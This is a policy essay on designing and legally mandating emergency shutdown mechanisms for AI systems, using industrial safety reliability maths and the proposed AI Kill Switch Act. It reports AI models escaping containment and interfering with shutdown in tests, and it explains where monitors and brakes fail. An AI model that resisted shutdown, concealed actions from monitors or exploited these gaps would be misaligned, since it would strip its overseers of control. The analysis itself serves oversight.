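Equipment in frequent or constant use has a different scale, based on dangerous failures per hour. An AI developer may need both scales. It probably suspends individual accounts every day, so it will soon notice if that function breaks. But it may never have shut down the whole model, and a fault in the shutdown mechanism can stay hidden for years.

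Engineers choose a level by estimating how severe an accident would be, how often people are exposed to it, whether they could avoid it, and how often the danger would arise without the brake. Wass (2004), in *Practical Guidelines and Procedure for SIL Ranking Under IEC 61508/61511*, shows the arithmetic. He treats one death in 1,000 years as tolerable for a whole industrial site and assumes that the site has 100 hazards that could each kill one person. That leaves one death in 100,000 years for each hazard. The brake's allowed probability of failure is then:

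tolerable frequency ÷ (frequency of the event × chance that someone is present × chance that they cannot avoid harm)

Suppose a dangerous fault occurs once in 20 years, someone is nearby a tenth of the time, and nobody nearby could escape. The brake's probability of failure can then be at most 0.00001 ÷ (0.05 × 0.1 × 1) = 0.002, which is level 2. If someone is always nearby, the limit drops to 0.0002, which is level 3. If people could also escape nine times out of ten, the limit returns to 0.002. Wass sets the tolerable frequency ten times lower for a hazard that could kill ten people, which adds roughly one level before he adjusts for there being fewer such hazards.

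AI systems that run infrastructure rate as high-exposure because a city's residents use water and electricity all the time. Avoidability depends more on the operator. In the example that Torres-Echeverria summarises, engineers can count a hazard as avoidable only if staff are alerted when the protection fails, have a separate way to shut down or escape, and have more than an hour, or a time that is definitely sufficient, to act. The waterworks whose night shift takes over too slowly would fail this test. Training the shift to take over well before bad water reaches the first houses could therefore lower the required integrity level by one.

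The saving matters because strong brakes are expensive. Torres-Echeverria reports that going up one level can add tens of thousands of dollars per protective function. Wass calculates what an upgrade from level 1 to level 2 is worth for a hazard that could kill one person. The remaining risk over 20 years is 0.0002 deaths, so even at £10 million a life, the upgrade is worth only about £2,000. If the remaining risk were a hundred times greater, it would be worth £200,000. This is the best argument for tiers, since a single strict standard would waste money on most systems.

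All these results depend on the tolerable risk, which each company in the process industries sets for itself. That would work badly for AI that controls public services, because most of the harm from a failure would fall on people outside the company. A government that wanted to use integrity levels would have to set the tolerable risk itself. Neither the American bill nor Article 14 of the EU AI Act sets one. Under the bill, the binding rules would be due 90 days after enactment, but the Secretary would have 180 days to publish voluntary standards for shutdowns.

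### What regular testing achieves

A brake that sits unused can break without anyone noticing, and the chance that it has broken grows until somebody tests it. If a test finds every fault and staff repair it immediately, the standard approximation is:

average probability of failure ≈ undetected failure rate × test interval ÷ 2

*Proof Testing… A key performance indicator for designers and end users* (Green and Bell, 2017) explains that the division by two assumes that a fault appears, on average, halfway between tests. A brake that develops 0.02 hidden faults a year has an average failure probability of 0.01 with yearly tests and about 0.0008 with monthly tests. Monthly testing moves the same equipment from the edge of level 1 into the range for level 3, although a full assessment also covers how its makers designed and built it.

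*Partial Proof Testing Example*, from Britain's workplace safety regulator, HSE, restricts the formula to brakes needed no more than once a year and no more than twice as often as staff test them. If emergencies come more often than tests, an emergency will probably reveal a brake fault before a test does.

Many tests also check only part of a system. HSE illustrates this with invented figures for a valve that develops 0.016 dangerous faults a year. With a full test every four years, the valve's average failure probability is 0.032. Adding a partial test every three months lowers this to 0.015, but even hourly partial tests could not bring it below 0.014, because only the full test reveals some faults.

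An AI company could easily make this mistake by checking that its control panel accepts a shutdown command without actually shutting the system down. Suppose faults occur at a rate of 0.02 a year, monthly checks of this kind find half of them, and the company carries out a real shutdown only every four years. The brake's average failure probability is then about 0.02, twice what it would be with one real shutdown a year and no monthly checks.

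A real shutdown test of a popular model would interrupt every customer, so companies have an understandable reason to avoid it. Chemical plants face a similar problem. HSE's *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems in the Onshore Chemical / Specialist Industry* notes that staff cannot test some components in the usual way while a plant is running. An AI developer can reduce the disruption by shutting down one data centre at a time while the others carry the load. It would still need to test stopping them all together occasionally, because separate shutdowns would not reveal a fault in the system that coordinates them.

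Under the U.S. House of Representatives text of the AI Kill Switch Act, a technical defect in the brake does not count as a violation if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. A shutdown system that was out of order for 30 days every year would be unavailable about 8 per cent of the time, which alone would put it near the weak end of level 1.

### Why a second brake may add little

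Two mediocre brakes can in principle combine into a very good one. If each fails 1 time in 20 and the failures are independent, both fail 1 time in 400 (0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025).

Independence between brakes is hard to achieve. Rausand's *Common Cause Failures* defines a common cause failure as one in which two or more items fail within a specified time because of a single shared cause, leaving the success of the system's mission uncertain. Suppose such a cause accounts for 2 percentage points of each brake's 5 per cent chance of failure. The chance that both fail is then about 0.02 + 0.03 × 0.03 = 0.0209, or 1 in 48. Adding the second brake reduces the chance of failure by a factor of about 2.4, compared with 20 if the brakes failed independently.

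Adding a third brake of the same kind would reduce the chance that every brake fails only from 1 in 48 to 1 in 50. With just two brakes, reducing the chance of a failure from a shared cause from 2% to 0.5% would bring it down to about 1 in 142, even if each brake still failed 1 time in 20. For AI systems, the shared cause may be a login service that both shutdown commands rely on, a network connection, or the only engineer who knows how to use either command. Placing the brakes in different layers of the system helps only if the layers don't share these dependencies.

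In some industries, engineers can look up what fraction of failures usually have a shared cause. Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015), in *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, derived these figures for the Norwegian petroleum industry from operating experience, but AI developers have no equivalent. Torres-Echeverria warns that two common methods for choosing an integrity level ignore shared causes, so a regulator would have to ask about those causes separately.

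### Where the method fails for AI

The calculations above need a failure rate, which for ordinary equipment can come from records. In Green and Bell's example, 14 of 750 identical devices failed dangerously over ten years, or about 0.002 dangerous failures per device per year. A developer with one shutdown system has no comparable records. As with capability tests, it would need about 300 trials in a row without a failure to show that the brake fails less than 1 time in 100, which would take 25 years of monthly tests.

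A shortage of data is only part of the difficulty. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, points out that hardware parts fail at random and at measurable rates, whereas software faults are systematic. A software fault is present from the start, causes a failure whenever the right conditions arise, and remains until someone changes the design. Standards therefore call for more rigorous development methods at each higher level, instead of a measured failure rate. Khlaaf argues that many of these methods don't carry over to machine learning, because a model's design determines how it learns but not what it learns.

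*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) takes a more optimistic view. It calculates a failure probability for an emergency braking system that uses a learned sign detector, treating each missed sign as a random failure on a random image. The system combines the detector's answers for several images. If the detector misses 1 sign in 10 and the system needs to detect the sign in two images out of three, it will fail about 3 times in 100, provided the misses are independent. Combining images doesn't help if fog obscures the sign in all three. The calculation is useful when developers know what conditions the system will meet, and they are far more likely to know this for a sign detector than for an agent that works on whatever its users request.

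However, a brake doesn't have to use AI. A relay that cuts the connection between an AI system and a set of pumps is ordinary hardware, and its manufacturer may have thousands of identical ones in service. Khlaaf's objection applies mainly to detecting when the relay should trip. HSE's method adds up the failure probabilities of the sensor, the logic and the part that acts, so a brake can't be more reliable than its sensor. If monitoring misses 1 dangerous action in 10 and the relay fails 1 time in 1,000, the brake fails about 1 time in 10, and a better relay would make almost no difference.

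A sensor that relies on machine learning can be weak by railway standards. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says AI models typically aim for 80 to 99 per cent accuracy, while the strictest railway level allows fewer than one dangerous failure in 100 million hours. The two figures measure different things, since many wrong answers do no harm. But a detector that checks one image a second with 99 per cent accuracy still makes 36 mistakes an hour.

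Some AI faults are also silent, meaning the system keeps producing confident, plausible outputs while it is wrong. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) proposes pairing a complex AI component with a much simpler monitor that engineers can verify. The monitor moves the system to a safe state when it detects a failure. This works well where a simple rule describes danger, such as a maximum water pressure, but nobody has an equally simple rule for judging whether an agent should have sent 200 emails.

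Updates are another problem because test results apply only to the version tested. If a vendor updates a model weekly and the operator tests the brake monthly, most versions will run untested. An external relay will still cut the connection, but the new model may go wrong more often, or in ways the monitor does not recognise.

Finally, the formulas assume that the brake is no more likely to fail in an emergency than at any other time. Designers of pressure valves try to make sure that high pressure doesn't cause the valve to stick. With AI, the behaviour that makes a stop necessary may include interfering with the brake, which the bill counts as a covered incident. If 1 emergency in 50 involved a system that had already disabled its brake, the probability of failure in an emergency would be at least 0.02, however often staff had tested the brake in normal conditions. Testing therefore has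 to include attempts to defeat the brake, and the results are harder to express as a failure rate.

### Standards for AI and functional safety

Standards bodies have begun to address these problems. ISO/IEC's technical report *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) covers using AI inside a safety function, using conventional safety functions to protect equipment that AI controls, and using AI to design safety functions. The second use is the most relevant to brakes because it keeps AI, which is hard to verify, out of the stop mechanism.

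The ISO/IEC TS 22440 series of technical specifications will follow the report. According to BSI, the British standards body, it covers the same three uses and adds general guidance on how security threats can affect safety. The part with worked examples, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, was still a committee draft when comments closed on 11 April 2026. ISO/PAS 8800 already covers AI in road vehicles and its unpredictable behaviour in unfamiliar conditions. A regulator writing rules for AI brakes today could borrow methods from these documents but would have to choose its own targets.

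### An illustrative set of requirements

The table below illustrates how tiers could become engineering requirements. No law or standard contains these figures. The test intervals are based on the assumptions that a brake develops 0.02 hidden faults a year and that each test finds every hidden fault present.

| Tier | Example | What the brake must do | Highest probability of failure | Full test |
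|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor harm | Customer chatbot | Suspend the service | No figure | When installed |
| Decisions about individuals | Program that sorts job applications | Suspend, with staff able to take over | 1 in 10 | Yearly |
| Local physical harm | Controller for one factory machine | Bring the machine to a safe state | 1 in 100 | Every six months |
| Critical infrastructure | Grid dispatch controller | Transfer to a backup or to staff, then disconnect the AI | 1 in 1,000 | Monthly |
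| Powerful general-purpose model | Model above a computing threshold | Throttle, disable tools, suspend accounts, shut down | 1 in 100 for the shutdown system alone | Every three months and after each major update |

The infrastructure target will usually require two brakes. If each fails 1 time in 50, together they meet the target only if shared causes disable both in no more than about 6 of every 10,000 emergencies. The second brake would therefore need its own power supply, network connection and login system, and staff would have to be able to use it when the first brake's control room was out of action.

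The target is lower for powerful models, even though they could do the most harm, because it is set at what a developer could demonstrate. If regulators required 1 in 10,000, developers would claim it on paper without being able to demonstrate it, and officials might then allow riskier uses because they trusted the number. The figure also leaves out detection, for which nobody can yet give a credible probability. A regulator worried about that gap would do better to limit what the model can access than to demand a more reliable switch.

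If a powerful model runs a power grid, the operator should also have to meet the infrastructure requirements. An updated model should not be allowed to control equipment until the operator has repeated the full test. The operator could keep the old version running in the meantime.

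## Where the brake is built and what it can stop

When a powerful model runs part of a power grid, the grid operator can disconnect the model from the equipment, and the developer can shut the model down for every customer. These brakes belong to different companies and have very different side effects. Microsoft wanted safety brakes at several levels of a system. The four main places to put a brake are the application, the service that runs the model, the data centre and the chip.

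Suppose a retailer uses an AI agent to run a warehouse. The agent comes from a software vendor, which rents the underlying model from a developer and serves 300 warehouses through a single account. The model runs in a cloud company's data centre. At 2 p.m. a supervisor notices that the agent is sending fresh food to the wrong cities. By then the agent has queued 40 tasks for the warehouse's robots, booked 12 lorries through a haulage company's website and ordered more stock from three suppliers.

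| Layer | Who controls the brake | What it stops | What else stops | What keeps running |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Application | The warehouse or the software vendor | New instructions from the agent to robots, hauliers and suppliers | Anyone who shares the agent's login | The model, and tasks already sent |
| Model service | The developer, or a cloud company that resells the model | The agent's next decision | The vendor's other 299 warehouses, or every customer of the model | The agent's software and logins, other models, and tasks already sent |
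| Data centre | The cloud company | Everything on the servers it isolates or turns off | Unrelated customers on the same servers | Copies of the model elsewhere, and tasks already sent |
| Chip | Whoever issues the chip's licence to operate | All computing on the chip once the licence expires | Every other program on the chip | Chips without the mechanism, and tasks already sent |

### Disconnecting the agent

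The supervisor's best first move is to cancel the agent's credentials, the logins and digital keys it uses to instruct other systems. The warehouse can do this without the vendor's help and without knowing why the agent went wrong. Staff can still direct the robots by hand.

People who have no control over the AI can also use this brake. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that after OpenAI's models broke into its systems in July, the company revoked and replaced the affected credentials and began replacing others as a precaution. Hugging Face could close off access to its own systems even though it could not switch off OpenAI's models.

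Cancelling a login may not stop an agent immediately. Many systems check a password once and then issue a temporary pass that stays valid for, say, an hour. If the warehouse cancels only the password, the agent can keep working until the pass expires. The agent may also have separate logins for the robots, the haulier and each supplier, and a supervisor in a hurry will probably miss one unless somebody has kept a list. If the agent uses an employee's login, cancelling it also locks out the employee, possibly just when the warehouse needs that person to take over. Each agent should therefore have its own logins.

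### Recalling tasks already sent

Cancelling the credentials leaves the 40 tasks in the robots' queue. If five robots each take three minutes per task, they will keep loading food for the wrong cities for another 24 minutes. Warehouse staff could press the robots' own emergency stop, and should if someone might get hurt, but emptying the queue is enough for a mistake about addresses.

Staff may have put 200 correct tasks in the same queue as the agent's 40, and they can remove the agent's tasks quickly only if the system records who created each one. EU trading rules already require investment firms to be able to identify the algorithm behind every order, and a warehouse could keep the same kind of record. Staff also need an account that can cancel the agent's tasks, because the agent's login no longer works.

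The bookings and orders are harder to recall because they are now in other companies' systems. The haulier may charge a cancellation fee, and a supplier may have already shipped the goods. A limit on the size or number of orders the agent can place without approval would help more than any brake applied afterwards.

Another approach is to make instructions expire. If the robots drop any task that has not been reconfirmed in the last five minutes, they will complete about eight more of the agent's tasks after the stop instead of 40. The confirmation has to come from a separate program that checks whether the agent still has permission to work, since a faulty agent would reconfirm its own mistakes. However, any network failure longer than five minutes would also empty the queue.

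### What agents on the market offer

Buyers can't assume that an agent comes with a usable stop. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 widely used agents as of 31 December 2025. Twenty of them had a documented way to pause or stop the agent. Four others act autonomously but have no documented way to stop them: Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot Breeze, IBM watsonx and n8n.

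On some business platforms, the only options are to stop every agent at once or withdraw the whole deployment. If the warehouse also uses agents from the same platform to process returns and answer customers, the supervisor has to stop all of them to stop one. A false alarm then disrupts more work, so a sensible supervisor will wait for stronger evidence before acting.

The researchers used public information and did not test how the agents behave. An agent may have a stop that isn't documented, and a documented stop may not work, or may halt the agent's next step but leave its queued tasks running. The researchers gave companies four weeks to correct the entries, but only four of the 30 sent substantive comments. The figures are therefore better evidence of what a customer can find out before buying than of how many agents people can stop.

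Twelve of the 30 agents provide no usage monitoring, or only a notice when the user reaches a limit, so a customer may not learn in time that an agent needs to be stopped. With five agents, including the browser agents from Perplexity and Browser Use, users can't easily intervene between giving a task and getting the result.

A company that receives an agent's requests may also want to block the agent, as the haulier might if bookings suddenly multiplied, but it first has to recognise which requests come from the agent. Staufer and colleagues found that only seven of the 30 publish stable identifiers and network addresses for this purpose. Only OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent attaches a digital signature to each request, which the recipient can verify. Six others look like an ordinary person's web browser, so a haulier trying to block one of them might block its human customers too.

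### Stopping the model

The model's developer can stop the agent from making further decisions even if the warehouse has lost control of its own software. Most of the abilities the AI Kill Switch Act would require belong to this layer.

Suspending an account can stop more than it needs to. The developer's customer is the software vendor, so suspending the vendor's account stops all 300 warehouses. Microsoft proposed in 2023 that, for sensitive uses, the company that deals directly with a customer should have to know who that customer is. Here, the vendor knows the warehouses and the developer knows only the vendor. If the vendor attached a code for each warehouse to its requests, the developer could stop one and leave the other 299 running without knowing the retailer's name.

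The developer can block a pattern of use across accounts. If the same fault appeared in several vendors' agents, the developer could refuse requests that fit the pattern, such as those that place unusually large orders. Some legitimate customers would lose service too, and an agent could still do damage through other requests.

Other companies besides the developer may run the model. Microsoft, for example, has offered OpenAI's models to its own customers from its own data centres. A developer that shuts down its service needs a way to make sure its resellers shut down theirs.

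The agent's software keeps running when the model stops answering. It still has its logins, and it may retry every few seconds or switch to another company's model. Nine of the 30 agents in the index explicitly let users choose among providers. Switching helps if the first model was faulty, but if the agent had bad instructions or a corrupted address file, the second model may well make the same mistakes, and the developer's stop will have achieved nothing. A developer should therefore send a distinct signal when it stops a customer for safety reasons, and the vendor's software should respond by halting the agent and alerting staff.

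OpenAI used this kind of brake on itself in September 2026, after one of its models got out of a test environment. *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (Kahn, 2026) quotes an OpenAI manager who said that "all inference" for the company's most capable models had stopped. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) describes a narrower stop, covering training, evaluations and use of those models with tools. A model without tools can still answer questions but can't act on other systems, so the narrower stop would remove most of the immediate danger and keep some of the benefit.

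OpenAI announced on 23 October that it had resumed training after tightening security and barring internet access, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). It had announced the pause four weeks earlier. Stopping research for that long is expensive, but if a developer withdrew a model for four weeks, warehouses that relied on it would face a different kind of loss.

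### The data centre

The main advantage of the licensed data centre in Microsoft's plan is that its brake works without the vendor's or the developer's software. A technician can disconnect a server from the network or cut its power.

Disconnecting a server from the network is usually better than cutting its power. It prevents programs on the server from reaching anything outside, and leaves the machine's memory and records intact for investigators. Cutting the power is more certain but loses whatever was only in memory, which might include the best evidence of what the agent was doing.

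A data centre operator normally knows which customer rents which servers, but not what the servers are used for, such as running a warehouse. So it could turn off the wrong machines, or a hospital's software along with the agent. A licence could require the operator to keep a current list of the critical systems in its building and the servers they use. Microsoft expected close and regular coordination between the company using the AI, the data centre operator and the regulator, and this list would be a sensible start.

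A shutdown in one building may also have no effect on the agent. Large models run in several data centres at once. Microsoft noted in 2023 that GPT-4 ran in multiple countries. Cloud services commonly send requests elsewhere when a site fails, because customers pay for service that survives a power cut. The agent's requests would go to another city, and the supervisor would see no change. To stop a model, the cloud company has to identify it and stop it at every site where it runs.

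This layer is easiest to use when the same company owns the model and controls the computers. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused its most advanced models in its research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools that reached the internet. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company restored a limited and more secure way to run code fairly quickly. It then examined each remaining type of work before letting it resume, and a significant number were still waiting on 18 August.

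OpenAI could choose what to stop because it knew what its own computers were doing. A cloud company would often have to stop either everything a customer was running or nothing. If a power company builds its own licensed data centre, as Microsoft suggested it could, it will also know what its computers are doing. But the same staff and login system may then control both the application's brake and the data centre's, so one failure would disable both.

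### The chip

In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed building controls into AI chips. In one version, a secure part of the chip would check for a digitally signed licence, which the chip's owner would have to renew periodically. Without a valid licence, the chip would slow down or stop working.

The Center was mainly concerned with national security, including enforcing export controls on advanced chips. If smugglers take a chip abroad, nobody in the United States can unplug it, but the issuer can refuse to renew its licence. The same method could stop a copy of a model outside its developer's control, provided the copy ran on chips with the mechanism.

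An expiring licence is a slow emergency brake. Suppose each chip needs a licence that lasts 30 days, and the expiry dates are evenly spread. If the issuer stops renewing licences for one data centre, a third of its chips will stop within ten days, and the last will stop after 30.

If licences lasted an hour, the issuer could stop every chip within an hour by refusing to renew them. However, a fault that prevented renewals for more than an hour would also stop the chips in every data centre. The issuer could instead send an immediate stop command, but an owner who wanted to keep running could block the connection the chip needs to receive it. An expiring licence doesn't have this weakness, because blocking the connection also prevents renewal.

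There is even less information at the chip than at the data centre about what is being computed. A chip may handle requests for a warehouse, a hospital and a school within the same second, and a refused licence stops all of them. Older chips without the mechanism would keep running for years. A chip-level control is therefore a plausible way to deny computing power to a hostile owner over weeks or months, but it would be a poor choice for the warehouse or a power grid.

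### People, timers and automatic triggers

A brake at any layer also needs a trigger. People are slower than an automatic trigger and may be unreachable, but they can consider context, such as whether an apparent attack is a planned security test.

The procedure OpenAI described on 18 August combines automatic detection with a human decision that has a time limit. One set of detectors inspects the model's internal activity as it produces each token (a word or part of a word). These detectors pass possible problems to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and any available reasoning. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity. If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within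 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

This time limit is the best part of the procedure, and Knight Capital's engineers had none. Under OpenAI's rule, people who still don't know what is happening after half an hour have to pause, even if they can't prove that the danger is real.

An agent that takes 60 actions a minute would take 1,800 during the half hour in which the teams decided, and another 1,800 if the alert took the full 30 minutes. The procedure also depends on people to carry out the pause. Nothing in the published description suggests that anything would stop if nobody answered the page.

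TechSpot reported that in the incident on 20 September, the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later, but an automatic shutdown failed and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. If this was a highest-priority alert, OpenAI's rule called for a pause about 45 minutes into the incident, about two hours before the run actually stopped.

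The evidence for the failed automatic shutdown is thinner than the evidence for the delay. *接连发生失控事件 OpenAI再次暂停其最先进模型训练* (吴, 2026), a report for the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV, gives the same times but doesn't mention an automatic shutdown. OpenAI's August description doesn't include one either, so the company may have added the shutdown in the weeks between. In any case, somebody knew about the alert within about 18 minutes, and the run continued for hours.

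A timer could close that gap. The system would automatically pause the activity after 30 minutes unless an authorised person cancelled the pause and gave a reason. A separate program would then check that the activity had stopped and, if it hadn't, disconnect the servers from the network without anyone having to notice the failure.

There is little reason to delay smaller stops. OpenAI's account of its safeguards for long-running models describes a monitor that follows all of an agent's work, pauses the session if the agent seems to be bypassing a restriction, and alerts the user to look more closely. A false alarm delays one user by a few minutes. If a service runs a million sessions a day and the monitor wrongly pauses one in 10,000, interrupting 100 people a day is tolerable. But if each of those alarms stopped the whole model, the service would hardly ever run.

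Users should not always be allowed to restart their own sessions. A warehouse manager with lorries waiting has a strong reason to decide the alarm was false, and a user who deliberately gave the agent a harmful task will restart the session. The vendor could require a second person to approve a restart after a serious alarm, or after the third alarm in a day.

OpenAI itself seems to regard human response times as a problem. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published eight days after the procedure, the company called for safeguards that work as fast as the agents do. But OpenAI estimates that constant monitoring uses roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the activity it monitors, so a company that spends $10 million running agents would spend about another $2 million monitoring them.

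The company therefore applies the system selectively. In August it was mandatory for reinforcement learning and for evaluations that used tools, on models at least as capable as OpenAI's Sol. For Astra, a more advanced model that OpenAI had not yet released, it was mandatory whenever the model was used with tools. OpenAI acknowledged that its earlier monitoring had not covered every run that used tools, and an automatic brake can't respond to unmonitored activity.

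### The brake as a target for attackers

A brake gives somebody the power to shut down a service that many people need, and critics can reasonably object that criminals or a hostile government will try to steal that power. An attacker who took over a developer's shutdown system could stop thousands of products at once. One who wanted to misuse the AI could disable the brake first. If the brake has an automatic trigger, an attacker might not need access to it, and could simply imitate dangerous behaviour until the system stopped itself.

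Most of these controls already exist. Developers can suspend accounts, cloud companies can turn off servers, and a warehouse can cancel a login. A law that made companies test and protect the controls on the application and the model service might leave them safer than they are now. But new controls, such as chip licences or a remote switch for a regulator, would give attackers a new target.

Another reply is that a brake can be built to do nothing except stop the system. An attacker who gains control of it can cause an outage but can't redirect the robots or open a valve. How reassuring this is depends on whether the system is safe when stopped. A retailer can manage for an afternoon without its warehouse agent, but an attacker who wants to disrupt a power grid only needs to stop its control software, unless a backup takes over.

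If a large shutdown needs two people's approval, an attacker has to steal two sets of credentials to trigger one, but a legitimate shutdown also takes longer. If a company names only two approvers and each is reachable 90 per cent of the time, both will be reachable only 81 per cent of the time. If any two of five people can approve, the figure rises to about 99.95 per cent, assuming that their absences are independent. A public holiday or a telephone failure could make several of them unreachable at once, so some of the five should live in other places and have another way to connect. Small stops, like cancelling one agent's login, should need only one person.

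The damage an attacker can do also depends on how much each brake controls. A switch on the warehouse wall stops one warehouse, and the attacker has to get into the building to use it. A developer's shutdown system affects every customer and probably works remotely. Someone who stole the key that signs chip licences could refuse renewals to whole countries, or grant them to chips that ought to stop. Long licences would limit the harm from refused renewals, since the chips would keep working for days or weeks while the issuer repaired the damage. But they also make the chip too slow as a brake.

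The objection therefore supports putting the everyday brake close to the equipment and keeping remote, wide-reaching brakes few and well guarded. It is a weak reason to have no brake, because an attacker who took control of the AI itself would then be harder to stop.

### Keeping the brake out of the system's reach

In tests, some AI models have interfered with attempts to shut them down, according to Live Science's *OpenAI's 'smartest' AI model was explicitly told to shut down*. A brake should therefore work without the cooperation of the system it is meant to stop.

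The warehouse can still ask the agent for a controlled stop first, but a separate program should start a timer when the request goes out. After 30 seconds, the program cancels the agent's logins, whether or not the agent has replied.

That program needs its own login and must run on a computer where the agent can't run or change anything. The agent must also have no access to the system that issues logins, or it could regain the access it had just lost. Companies may want to grant that access because agents are useful for routine IT work, such as setting up accounts for new employees. The warehouse could let the agent prepare a new account but require a person to activate it.

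The evidence that triggers the brake should also be separate from the agent. If the supervisor learns where the food is going only from the agent's reports, a faulty agent can report that everything is fine. The haulier's booking confirmations are a better source because they come from a system the agent doesn't control. A simple program could compare them with the original customer orders and raise an alarm after the first wrong city.

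## Who may order a stop and on what evidence

A law can require a company to have a brake without letting anybody else order the company to use it. Under Article 14 of the EU AI Act, for example, the provider builds the stop and the people who oversee the system decide when to press it. The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to keep a working brake and would separately let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a stop. Congress could pass the requirement without the power to order a stop, but passing only the power would make little sense, because a company might receive an order it had no means of carrying out.

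### Operators, providers, regulators and courts

The operator is usually in the best position to order the first stop. A water company can see that a chemical dose is too high, knows which houses are downstream and can disconnect the pumps without anyone's permission. But it can't see whether the same software is failing in other towns. It also has a reason to wait, because it pays for the interruption, while its customers bear much of the harm if the system keeps running.

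A provider can spot the same fault across hundreds of customers and stop the model for all of them. But it usually knows much less about what else will stop as a result, and it loses sales and reputation by stopping it.

A regulator can weigh the harm to everyone and force a company to stop if it refuses. But it lacks the company's records and engineers, and the official in charge may have political reasons to act or hold back. Even with full legal authority, a regulator depends on the company to carry out the order, as the German broadcaster DW pointed out about the American bill.

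Courts are the most independent option, but they are better at reviewing a stop than ordering one. Judges know only what the parties tell them and can seldom decide within the minutes or hours an emergency allows.

It makes sense for operators and providers to stop a system whenever they see fit, for a regulator to step in when they won't, and for a court to check the regulator soon afterwards. The House bill roughly follows this pattern but gives operators no role. Under the bill, a water company would have no right to demand that a developer stop a faulty model, or to object if the government stopped a model its pumps relied on.

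### What would allow the government to act

Under the U.S. House of Representatives text, the Secretary could issue an emergency order only after a "covered incident", which means any of these events:

- Somebody or something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the technology down.
- The technology does something that its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
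- The technology conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- The technology pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

A minimum level of harm applies only to unintended conduct that causes deaths or economic damage. If Knight Capital's trading software had been a covered AI system, the company's 2012 losses would have passed the $100 million minimum after about ten minutes. The Cruise crash, which injured one pedestrian, would have fallen far short.

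The sabotage trigger would apply even if an employee, rather than the AI, blocked a shutdown, which is sensible because the brake has failed either way. Concealment will be harder to establish. Investigators can compare what a model did with what it reported, but they can only infer whether it intended to conceal anything.

### The procedure, step by step

| Step | Who acts | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
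| Report a covered incident | Company | 15 days after becoming aware of it |
| Issue an order | Secretary, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence | None |
| Preserve the model's weights and operating records, notify users, confirm that it has carried out the order | Company | As soon as practicable |
| Verify compliance by an audit, inspection or similar review | Secretary | None |
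| Report to Congress | Secretary | None |
| Petition for reconsideration | Company | 48 hours after the order |
| Decide the petition | Secretary | 5 days after the petition; silence counts as refusal |
| Ask a federal appeals court for review | Company | 60 days after the order |

The bill gives companies 15 days to report an incident, which is a long time in an emergency. The Secretary could act sooner on information from a victim or the press, and could subpoena documents. But if nobody outside the company has noticed the incident, the government may not learn of it for two weeks. A better rule would require a short notice within a day and keep the 15-day deadline for the full report.

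Preserving the weights lets investigators examine the model later, but it also leaves a dangerous model that someone could steal or restart after the shutdown. The bill should require the company to encrypt the weights and restrict access to them, but it does not. The company must notify users "to the extent practicable", but only once the order has been issued, so a hospital may get little or no warning before it loses its software.

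The audit would check whether the company had obeyed the order, not whether the Secretary was right to issue it. The company can challenge the order by petitioning the department that issued it, but the petition does not suspend the order. A company that used its full 48 hours could wait seven days for an answer. The company can apparently go to the United States Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit without petitioning first. It must file within 60 days, but the judges have no deadline for deciding. The court could probably suspend the order in the meantime under its general powers, though the bill does not mention this.

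A more serious omission is an expiry date for the order. It would stand until the Secretary withdrew it or a court overturned it, and the bill has no test for when a model may restart. The order could instead lapse after, say, 14 days unless the Secretary renewed it with new evidence. That would still deal with the emergency, and it would require the Secretary to reconsider once the facts were clearer.

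A company that broke the rules would face a civil penalty of up to $2 million a day, or up to $20 million a day if it violated the emergency provisions. Before imposing a penalty, the Secretary would have to give the company notice and a chance to be heard, and consider its good faith and whether it had reported itself. The largest fine comes to $7.3 billion over a year, so a developer that earned more than that from a model each year would take in more by leaving it on than the fine would cost. Such a company would have more to fear from the Attorney General, who could ask a federal court to enforce the order.

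The bill's 30-day period for correcting technical defects also seems to apply to emergency orders. A company whose shutdown system failed when it was ordered to stop might therefore owe no penalty if it repaired the fault within that period.

### An incident that "has occurred"

The bill's sponsors are Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. Its text requires the Secretary to determine that a covered incident "has occurred". The announcement by Lieu's office, however, describes a power over AI systems that "can cause" catastrophic harm. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, similarly said the government could act when a deployed system "poses a credible risk".

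If a developer found in testing that a model already on sale could give real help with making a biological weapon, but nobody had yet used it that way, the Secretary could not order a stop on that ground, however strong the evidence. The bill mentions credible risk in the part about the graduated measures that the Secretary must consider requiring, but that part concerns what companies must be able to do and doesn't widen the power to give orders.

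The drafters could have allowed the government to order a stop before an incident, as they allowed early action elsewhere in the bill. The Secretary may ask the Attorney General to sue over a violation that "is about to occur". As written, the bill would let the government go to court before a company broke a reporting rule but make it wait for an incident before stopping a dangerous model.

There is a decent argument for waiting for an incident before ordering a stop, because a past event is easier to prove than a prediction and requiring one gives a government less room to invent a pretext. But some incidents that qualify are minor, which undermines this argument. A Secretary who feared a future attack could justify the order by citing a small act of concealment from the previous month, and the review would then examine that act instead of the prediction.

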